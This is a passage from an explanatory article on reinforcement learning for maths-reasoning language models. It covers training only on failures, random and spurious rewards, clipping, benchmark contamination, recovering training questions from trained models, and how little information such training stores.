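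In the one-sided runs, the researchers had to switch off the step that subtracts the average mark. Every answer in a batch had the same mark, so subtracting the average would have left zero and the model would have learned nothing.

They tested the models using Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model gets the right answer at the first attempt. Pass@256 measures how many problems it can solve at all, given plenty of attempts. To estimate Pass@k for a problem, they sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones, and worked out the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one:

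1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 4 of 256 answers to a problem are correct, the problem scores 1.6 per cent at k = 1, 69 per cent at k = 64 and 100 per cent at k = 256.

The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results, in per cent, on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder American competition. The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training.

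| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 8 | AIME, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |

On MATH, failure-only training came within a point of GRPO at the first attempt, and it still solved as many problems in 256 attempts as the base model. Success-only training was nearly as good at the first attempt but fell behind when the models had more attempts. Zhu and colleagues summarise the success-only model as falling below the base model when the number of attempts, k, is above 8. On MATH it was already below at k = 4, while on AIME 2025 it stayed within a point of the base model from k = 8 to k = 128.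 The failure-only model's lead over the base model on AIME 2025 at k = 256 comes from only two of the 30 problems.

The contrast was greater for Qwen3-4B. Failure-only training brought it to 94.0 per cent Pass@1 and 98.0 per cent Pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. Success-only training did not improve the model, and made it significantly worse at some values of k. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-4B scores 94.5 and 97.8 without this training. Failure-only training and GRPO therefore made an ability the model already had in thinking mode available with thinking mode off.

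The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The GRPO and PPO runs included a small penalty for moving away from the base model, which the success-only and failure-only runs did not. Every run also had a very small bonus for varied output, so the failure-only models did not learn purely from their mistakes. The success-only models had the same bonus, so it alone can't explain why they did worse than the failure-only models.

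### Where the lost probability goes

An example with a single token shows how penalties can lead to right answers. Suppose a model has written "17 × 24 =" and has four possible next tokens. The token 408 is the right answer, 340 begins another correct solution (340 + 68 = 408), and 398 and 388 are wrong. The advantage is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The step size is 1, which exaggerates the changes.

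As with the three-action policy, a success raises the sampled token's score by one minus its probability and lowers every other token's score by that token's probability. A failure changes each score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Next token | Probability before | After 408 succeeds | After 398 fails | After 388 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 (wrong) | 50% | 28% | 32% | 58% |
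| 408 (right) | 30% | 56% | 43% | 28% |
| 340 (also leads to 408) | 15% | 12% | 19% | 12% |
| 388 (wrong) | 5% | 4% | 6% | 1% |

Training the model on a success with the token 408 makes 340 less likely, although 340 also leads to the right answer. When the model is trained on a failure with 398, both 408 and 340 become more likely, and 408 gains more only because it was more likely to begin with.

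Zhu and colleagues also point out that penalising wrong answers does little harm to the model's grammar. If a wrong answer contains a word that the model was 99 per cent sure of, the penalty lowers that word's score by only 0.01. They add that the updates stop once the model stops making the mistake.

The paper's formulas give smaller changes because they differentiate the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every score change by the sampled token's probability. The score of 398 would fall by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and that of 388 by 0.0475 instead of 0.95. Each update would have the same direction, but rare mistakes would have little effect. However, the training used the ratio of current to earlier probability, and on the first update the gradient of this ratio equals the gradient of the logarithm. The larger numbers are therefore a better guide to what happened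 in the experiment.

With the larger numbers, penalising a rare mistake can backfire. In the last column of the table, penalising 388 makes the more common mistake, 398, even more likely and both correct options less likely. Updates from rare tokens are also large in practice. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), a study of GRPO-style training, found that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times the size of the full gradient. Tokens with a probability above 0.8 produced a gradient half the size of the full gradient.

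### The same average, with different results

Penalties that backfire don't prevent learning, because the model samples 398 ten times as often as 388. Training only on successes makes the same change on average as training only on failures, because the two differ only in their baseline, which doesn't affect the average update. If the marks are 1 and 0, using only the successes is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and using only the failures is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. In the example, successes alone raise the score of 408 by an average of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.165, and failures alone raise it by 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165.

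Clipping and the reuse of answers make this only approximately true in real training, but the more important difference is probably how chance results build up. Suppose training has eliminated 398 and 388, leaving only the two correct options. A failure-only rule makes no further changes, while a success-only rule keeps strengthening whichever option the model happens to sample until the policy settles on one, as in linear reward-inaction. If that approach doesn't work on a harder problem, the model has no other to try.

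The entropy measurements fit this explanation. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. It fell quickly in success-only training and stayed close to the base model's level in failure-only training. GRPO and PPO were in between. GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group are right, which may partly explain why it preserved more variety than success-only training.

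Zhu and colleagues also trained on both correct and incorrect answers, but gave the correct ones a tenth of the weight. This is equivalent to a baseline of about 0.91. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 76.6 per cent on MATH at the first attempt, slightly better than GRPO, and 96.7 per cent with 256 attempts. Training on failures alone made performance noticeably worse when it continued for hundreds of updates, but the weighted version did not have this problem. Training therefore seems to need some successes to sustain the improvement, even though failures alone can start it.

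### Solving fewer problems overall

Training on both kinds of answer can also reduce a model's coverage, the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO and tested each on four maths benchmarks. Pass@1 rose in all twelve comparisons. But with hundreds of attempts or more per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than its base model in ten of the twelve. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@1 on the Minerva benchmark rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent, while its Pass@256 fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent.

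Part of the explanation is that different problems share parameters, as the lever-pressing machine's two situations did. In a language model, a small update on one solution changes another's log-probability roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two solutions' gradients. Nguyen and colleagues collected correct solutions from the base model and tracked their probabilities during training. On average, these solutions became less and less likely as the model learned to solve other problems, an effect the researchers call negative interference.

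The base model sometimes solved problems by writing computer code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Words worked better on the training problems, and the model used code less and less as training went on. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, so the model was losing the better approach for those problems.

To reduce this effect, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on Minerva to 30.4 per cent at the first attempt and 71.7 per cent with 256 attempts. Like failure-only training, the method avoids strengthening answers to problems the model already solves easily.

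A theoretical result suggests that coverage can collapse even without shared parameters or chance in sampling. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy initially chooses a best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE then makes the best answers extremely rare, and recovery takes an enormous number of further updates, although the average reward rises throughout.

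The construction needs answers that earn partial credit, so this can't happen in quite the same way when answers are marked only right or wrong. With a single question, the expected reward is then the probability of a right answer, so one can't go up while the other goes down. The losses that Nguyen and colleagues measured are more likely to come from shared parameters, and perhaps from chance in sampling.

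### Which mistakes matter

In ordinary GRPO training, which uses successes and failures together, the failures may have more influence on the direction of the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares the full gradient with two others, one from answers with positive advantages and one from answers with negative advantages. For each layer of the network, it takes the 128 strongest directions in each gradient and measures the average angle between the full gradient's set and each of the other two, where 0 degrees means the sets match and 90 degrees means they have nothing in common. The full gradient was closer to the negative-advantage gradient, at an average of 28.0 degrees, than to the positive-advantage gradient, at 40.5 degrees.

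The paper concludes that learning depends more on correcting errors than on reinforcing successes. The angles don't establish this, because they measure how closely each part of the gradient resembles the full gradient, not how much that part improves the model. Each part would be expected to resemble the full gradient to some extent because it is included in it. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss failures as a minor part of what GRPO learns from.

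Some failures may also be more useful than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They reversed the usual reward, giving the highest reward to well-presented reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In one case, a separate scoring model rated such a solution higher (3.34) than a correct one (3.21).

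The researchers then used these solutions to continue training three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Each training example paired one of the model's own correct answers with a wrong one. The method, called direct preference optimisation, makes the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one.

| Average score on seven benchmarks | Reinforcement learning only | Then ordinary wrong answers | Then plausible wrong answers |
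|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible mistakes worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but it added only about a quarter to half a point to the results of reinforcement learning alone. Di and colleagues advertise an improvement of 2.03 points for the first model, which matches its lead over a different method that trained the model to imitate wrong reasoning. The first model also did worse on three of the seven benchmarks than it had after reinforcement learning alone.

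Their explanation is that ordinary mistakes are too easy to tell apart from correct solutions. The ordinary wrong answers mostly contained obvious logical errors, while the plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem in otherwise coherent reasoning. This seems reasonable, but the experiment used pairs of answers rather than policy-gradient penalties, so it is only indirect evidence about failure-only training.

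### When "wrong" is enough

A penalty can help only if the model already gives some good alternative a reasonable probability. If 388 had been the right answer in the earlier example, penalising 398 would have raised the probability of 388 from 5 to just 6 per cent, and that of the wrong answer 408 from 30 to 43 per cent. If the right token had a probability of one in a million, its score would have risen by only a millionth.

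Nguyen and colleagues make the same argument, and their experiments with GRPO support it. The trained model improved on problems that the base model was already fairly likely to solve. On problems that the base model was unlikely to solve, training tended to make correct solutions even less likely. GRPO also gets no signal from a question if every answer in the group is wrong. Zhu and colleagues' failure-only rule does update the model in this case, but most of the probability taken from those answers may go to other wrong answers.

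Their results also fit this limit. Failure-only training greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first attempts on MATH but left its Pass@256 unchanged at 96.9 per cent. Qwen3-4B roughly matched its own thinking mode. A stricter test would apply failure-only training to a model that almost never produces right answers, and to models from other families. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which start out strong at maths and which other researchers have improved even with random rewards.

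The limit also helps explain why Zhu and colleagues found penalties so effective, although Thorndike had lost confidence in them. Thorndike's word lists were arbitrary, so a person who heard "wrong" had no reason to prefer the right answer to the remaining wrong ones. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 63 per cent of the MATH problems at the first attempt, so when a penalty made a wrong answer less likely, the right answer often gained the most probability.

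Training only on failures also works without the later reward that Thorndike thought punishment depended on. It preserves variety but never rewards the answers the model finds. Right answers become more likely because training makes wrong ones less likely.

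## Language models trained on random rewards

Zhu and colleagues tested their failure-only method on Qwen models, one of which also improves when rewards are unrelated to whether its answers are right. In 2025, researchers replaced the program that checked answers with random rewards, and the model's maths score still rose by more than 20 percentage points. This is a problem for the idea that success strengthens behaviour, because random rewards contain no information about success.

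### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

Apart from the step size, a REINFORCE update is (R − b) × ∇ ln π(a). If the reward R is independent of the action, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

average update = (average of R − b) × (average of ∇ ln π(a)) = 0

The average of ∇ ln π(a) is zero for any policy, which is why a baseline doesn't change the average update. A coin-toss reward acts as a fluctuating baseline, so the average update it produces is zero whether the coin usually comes up 1 or 0.

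A policy can drift even when its average update is zero. Suppose a softmax policy has two equally likely actions, A and B, and the step size and baseline are both 0.5. If it samples A and the coin gives a reward of 1, A's probability rises to 56 per cent. The next action is sampled from this changed policy, and the update rule doesn't pull the scores back to their old values. After 16 updates, a typical run has drifted to about 70/30 in favour of one action or the other. Neither action is favoured on average over many runs, but a single run can look as though the policy has learned a preference.

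The drift can become permanent if every action earns a reward. Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability and learns by linear reward-inaction, with each reward closing a fifth of the gap between the sampled action's probability and 1. If the policy samples A first, A's probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent. On the next step it either rises to 68 per cent, with probability 0.6, or falls to 48 per cent, with probability 0.4. Across all policies that sample A first, A's average probability therefore stays at 60 per cent, and the same holds at every later step. Since this rule always settles on one action, 60 per cent of these policies must settle on A. A policy is thus more likely to settle on the action it sampled first, even though both actions earn the same reward.

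Policies drift differently under other update rules. Chen, Li and colleagues analysed one such rule with random rewards and two actions in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). On average, a fairly balanced policy becomes more one-sided, but a policy that already favours one action by more than about 82 to 18 becomes more balanced.

### Five kinds of reward

This drift does not depend on whether answers are right or wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using five different rewards, one of them random. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4 per cent before training.

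| Reward | What earned a mark of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the randomly rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards help. Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward of 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, though at different speeds. When the chance was zero, nothing changed, because every answer in a group got the same reward.

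The effect of rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain than the effect of random rewards. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them may have been mostly sound. To earn the reward, the model also had to produce an answer that the software could read.

Of eight other models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the incorrect reward, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with spurious rewards. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with true rewards.

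Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did and the other models didn't. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained Python code. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the program and then predicted the output. Its answers were right 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent.

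Making the Qwen model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The first result is good evidence that using code more often can improve the Qwen model's score. But more frequent code use can't fully explain the gain from training. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, it would have raised the score to only about 59 per cent, well short of the 71 per cent reached after training. The model also became less repetitive during training, which may have helped.

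### Can clipping favour old habits?

Random rewards might increase the use of code because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. Once a token's probability is more than 20 per cent higher than when the model generated it, the software ignores rewards for that token but still applies penalties. Random rewards and penalties are equally common, so training then lowers the token's probability on average. Once the probability is more than 20 per cent below its original value, the software ignores penalties but still applies rewards, so training raises it on average.

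Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. If a token's probability starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes the probability back when it passes either one. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen what the model was already very likely to write, even though the rewards are random.

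Only tokens whose probability starts above 83 per cent avoid the downward push completely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65 per cent of its answers, so clipping could have reinforced its use of code only on questions where its preference for code was already stronger than its average. Those gains would then have had to spread to other questions through shared parameters.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the rise in code use and accuracy did not recur within 650 steps. Runs with different random starting points improved or got worse by chance. The researchers first left the exact mechanism open, but they present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

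Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same model, which often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The small correction could still matter, because the unclipped part averages to zero over many updates and the correction does not. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this ratio is, but if performance without clipping really does rise and fall by chance, a handful of runs is too few to settle the dispute.

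Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. With true rewards, the right answers' rewards would exceed the group average by a combined 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. Random rewards reduce this total by an average of 12 × 4/16 = 3, leaving an average signal of zero. The result is the same for any number of right answers. The calculation can explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

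### Had the model seen the test?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have had an advantage on this test. Its developers trained it on an enormous amount of text from the web, where the MATH problems and their solutions are easy to find. When training data includes test questions, which researchers call contamination, a model may recall the answers instead of working them out.

Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model completed any question exactly.

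They then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The answers often had long decimals, so the true reward gave partial credit for coming close. With true rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. When they rewarded wrong answers, the model's performance quickly collapsed.

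Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards, through clipping, helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Their completion test leaves little doubt that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but it is less clear that recalled answers produced the gains. Shao and colleagues found that the model remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which simple recall can't explain. The generated problems are also pure arithmetic, unlike MATH-500, as well as being new to the model, and it may have had no better method for them that training could bring out.

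*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside the network. It selects examples by assuming that a question was leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model could also start getting a question right because it switched to code or put its answer in the expected format.

Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the explanation because a version of Llama trained further on a stronger model's answers also improved with random rewards. With clipping off, its score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the gain disappeared. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out contamination.

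The size of the original gain is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results, and found that most of the papers had reported scores that were substantially too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the debate, gives the correct starting score as 64.3 per cent instead of 49.4. If so, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points instead of 21.4.

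The model is sensitive to how people ask the questions. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that prompting it with meaningless placeholder text raised its score by 19.4 per cent with no training. Much of the apparent learning from random rewards may have been learning to handle the test's format.

### Random rewards as a probe

A more recent study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids leaked answers because its main experiments use newly generated problems. The researchers used random rewards to find out what a model can nearly do. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, whose developers have released checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points in training. The main problems resembled school maths questions, but the researchers also used an existing set of Python programming problems.

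In one experiment, two checkpoints were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general training on web text, and the other from slightly later, after a little training on more selective, task-focused data. Each combination of answers and checkpoint had 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Source of the answers | Mean gain of the earlier checkpoint | Mean gain of the later checkpoint |
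|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The coin flips rewarded the same answers in both cases, so the difference must come from the checkpoints. This is evidence against the idea that a model's gains depend only on how many of its wrong answers get rewarded by accident.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Neither version contained problems to solve, so training must have brought out some general way of responding to the instruction. They accept that this may be something shallow, such as a more reliable way of choosing words.

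Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, provided that no decision in the training depends on correctness. Picking out the best run breaks that condition, so the best results need careful interpretation. The averages are a fairer guide, and they vary widely. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the mean change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

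Chance drift could produce some of these average gains, because a model with low accuracy has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose the probability of a right answer depends on a single score, and a score of −2 gives a probability of 12 per cent. If chance is equally likely to move the score up or down by 2, the probability becomes either 50 or 2 per cent. The average probability rises to 26 per cent, although the average score is still −2. The later checkpoint in the paired experiment started at 13.5 per cent, so it may have benefited in this way. By the same arithmetic, a model that starts at 88 per cent would fall to an average of 74. Drift of this sort moves average accuracy towards 50 per cent, so it can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from somewhere between 49 and 64 per cent to 71.

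### Skinner's superstitious pigeons

In 1948 Skinner published an experiment in which hungry pigeons also received rewards that didn't depend on what they did. A feeder offered them food every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed distinct routines. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner.

Skinner called this superstition. He thought the food strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when the food arrived. The bird then did this more often, so it was more likely to be doing it when food next came. Linear reward-inaction can settle on the first action it tries through the same process.

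In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag reported a repeat of the experiment in which they recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Nearly all the birds ended up pecking as the food became due, while more varied activities, such as turning, mostly happened earlier in the interval. In most birds, pecking replaced what they had been doing when food came at the start of training. On Skinner's account, the food should have kept strengthening that original behaviour. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds were mainly doing what pigeons tend to do when they expect food.

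The disagreement about language models is similar. Learners that start out the same should end up with different habits if chance determines the behaviour, and with similar habits if existing tendencies do. The unclipped runs of Shao and colleagues ended up with different habits, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B moved towards code under all the spurious rewards. The comparison is limited because Skinner's schedule, which rewards every action alike, would have no effect in GRPO.

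### Which part of "success strengthens" survives

With random rewards, each update still makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive. That part of the law of effect holds because the designers built it into the update rule. But the reward no longer depends on whether the answer succeeds, so there is no reason for the strengthened answers to be better than the others.

Behaviour can still improve with random rewards, through clipping, chance or a better habit that the model already had. To show that a model learned from its successes, researchers therefore need to compare its gain with the gain the same model would have made with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, true rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. But for the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of general training, Mao and colleagues measured an average gain of 79.5 points with true rewards and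 4.3 with random ones.

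## Searching trained models for traces of their episodes

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 questions word for word because they were in the text used for its general training. Reinforcement learning might leave similar traces of a model's attempts. Researchers have begun to look for these traces, partly because companies keep their training data secret and partly because a benchmark is a poor measure of a model that was trained on its questions.

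### Getting the questions back out

Late in training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, they put every conversation into a template with special markers where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the opening of this template, up to the point where a user would start typing, and let it continue. The model generated both the user's question and the answer. Because the markers had appeared mostly in late training, the question was likely to resemble one from that stage.

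They measured resemblance with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each generated text with every text in the training set and counted it as memorised if its best match scored above 0.95 out of 1. The usual method, counting differences between characters, misses some obvious copies. For example, one model reproduced an arithmetic question from its supervised training but changed the incorrect answer choices. The embedding score was 0.986, while the character score was 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9. However, the embedding score can also be high when two questions are only of the same type and have different numbers.

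For reinforcement learning, they tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with about 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained with PPO on a public set of questions and answers. In 100,000 samples, it very consistently wrote a question, then some reasoning, then an answer. Some of the questions matched the training set word for word, including one that asked for the quotient when 3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2 is divided by 2 + 3z.

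This surprised the researchers, because policy-gradient training rewards the model's answers and has no step that makes the questions more likely. They compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many of the probabilities had risen, some from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. At the higher probability, a question should appear about once in 100,000 samples.

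Barbero and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. Shared parameters may contribute, since the model's answer to the division problem starts by restating the problem, and making that answer more likely could also make the question more likely. The model might also have become more likely to write maths questions in general after this opening, including ones it never practised. Comparing the rise with that of similar questions left out of training would help distinguish these explanations.

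### Questions and attempts

Only the question in the recovered text is good evidence of memory, although the text looks like a complete episode. The answer, z³ − 2z² + 3z − 17/3, follows from the question, so a model that can do long division doesn't need to remember it. The reasoning is a new sample from the finished policy. Barbero and colleagues point out that the reasoning the model wrote during training was never part of the dataset, so they had no original to compare the recovered reasoning with.

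To show that a model had reproduced one of its own attempts, an investigator would need the trainer's logs and a match too close to be a coincidence. Some similarity would prove little, because the finished policy is almost the same as the policy that produced the last attempts in training. The recovered text contains traces of the training questions, but it isn't an episodic record because it doesn't show how many times the model tried the question or which attempts earned a reward.

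The generated questions were still useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 57,000 questions with reinforcement learning, had it generate 100,000 samples, and removed the faulty ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of the rest, and it did about as well as the first model on four maths benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of faithful copying than it seems, because some Qwen models improve on maths even with random rewards.

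### Was this question in the training data?

A membership test is meant to determine whether a model was trained on a given question. The usual tests look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, which suits training that directly raises the probability of its examples. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed for reinforcement learning, which tends to narrow a model's answers to a few well-rewarded approaches.

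In their test, Self-Critique, they first get the model's most likely answer, then show the model that answer and ask for a different solution. They measure the entropy, or uncertainty, at each token of both answers. If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the model has probably stuck to the same approach despite the request, and they treat this as a sign that the model practised the question.

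Tao and colleagues added known questions to the reinforcement-learning data and checked whether the Self-Critique test could pick them out. They scored the test by the chance that it ranks a random practised question above a random unpractised one, so guessing scores 0.5. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one of their two main models and 0.64 on the other. Three tests based on the probability of the text averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

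The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its figures for the AIME 2025 competition imply one. The model had practised 15 of the 30 problems. Tao and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.7647, which here equals twice the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and 15. The only whole numbers that fit are 13 correct detections and 6 false alarms. So even with the cut-off that best separated the two groups, the test wrongly flagged 6 of the 15 problems the model had not practised.

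A false-alarm rate of 40 per cent makes the test unreliable for judging individual questions. Suppose a model has practised 100 out of 10,000 suspect questions. At these rates, the test would flag about 87 of the 100 and 3,960 of the rest, so the model would have practised only about 2 per cent of the flagged questions. Thirty problems is a small sample, so the true rates could be quite different.

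The test is also less reliable when a model has already been exposed to the questions in general training. It scored only 0.59 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems included in many models' general training, but 0.88 on the 10% of its questions that showed the least sign of earlier exposure.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's internal activations instead. It found that practised questions produce unusual activations, which among other things react more strongly to small disturbances. Its test outperformed those that use only the model's output. But like Self-Critique, the test estimates whether the model practised a question, not what the model wrote or how the checker marked the answer.

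### One bit per verdict

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. It carries less when the result is predictable, averaging 0.47 bits if the model is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.08 bits if it is right 99 per cent of the time. The text of an attempt usually carries far more. If each of 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.8 when the model chose it, specifying the text would take about 322 bits.

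Thinking Machines estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning takes in about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised training. The total can still be large, because training can include millions of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million. At one bit each, that is about as much information as the plain text of a 110,000-word novel.

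Suppose the starting model, the questions and every random choice in training are fixed, so only the checker's verdicts can vary. There are at most 2ᴺ possible sequences of N verdicts, so training can produce at most 2ᴺ different models. The model therefore can't learn more than N bits about which answers the checker accepts.

The limit doesn't apply to what the parameters might retain about the attempts themselves, because each update also depends on the tokens the policy sampled. In the earlier example of a three-action policy, each of the 36 possible histories of two episodes led to different final scores. The scores therefore held about 5.2 bits about the episodes, although the two verdicts carried at most two bits.

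We also can't infer from the limit how much behaviour can change. A single bit is enough to choose between two very different ways of answering, if the model already has both. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* mentions a common argument that reinforcement learning supplies so little information that it can only bring out behaviour the base model already has. That conclusion may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the bit count, since a few million bits could describe a lot of new behaviour.

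### Learning with thirteen numbers

A limit on storage is more useful for ruling out records, because a model can't keep more than its changed parameters can hold. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this storage to almost nothing. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps all of a model's original parameters fixed and adds a change of this form to its weight matrices:

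change in W = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix W, and each P is a random matrix that the researchers fix before training. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which set how much of each random matrix to use. Many weight matrices can share the same few numbers, so even a large model can have as few as one trained parameter.

The table shows the results, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO training on hard maths problems. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from another team's work.

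| Trained parameters | MATH-500 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training only 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training all of them. The paper's headline result is 91 per cent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. Its text gives the starting score as 76 per cent, but its results table gives 88.2 per cent for this model and 76.0 for a smaller one. The gain on GSM8K may therefore be about 3 points instead of 15.

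In the run in the table, the model made eight attempts at each of 8,523 problems in each of three passes, or about 205,000 attempts. Training changed only 13 numbers in the model. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, about one bit per thousand attempts. At 32 bits each, they would hold 416. The trained model therefore can't contain even the verdicts of most of its attempts, let alone their text.

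This is stronger evidence than a failed search, because even a better search couldn't find records that don't fit in the changed parameters. It shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model without leaving a record of most episodes. But ordinary training changes many more parameters, which have plenty of room for records, so the same argument can't show that ordinary training leaves no records.

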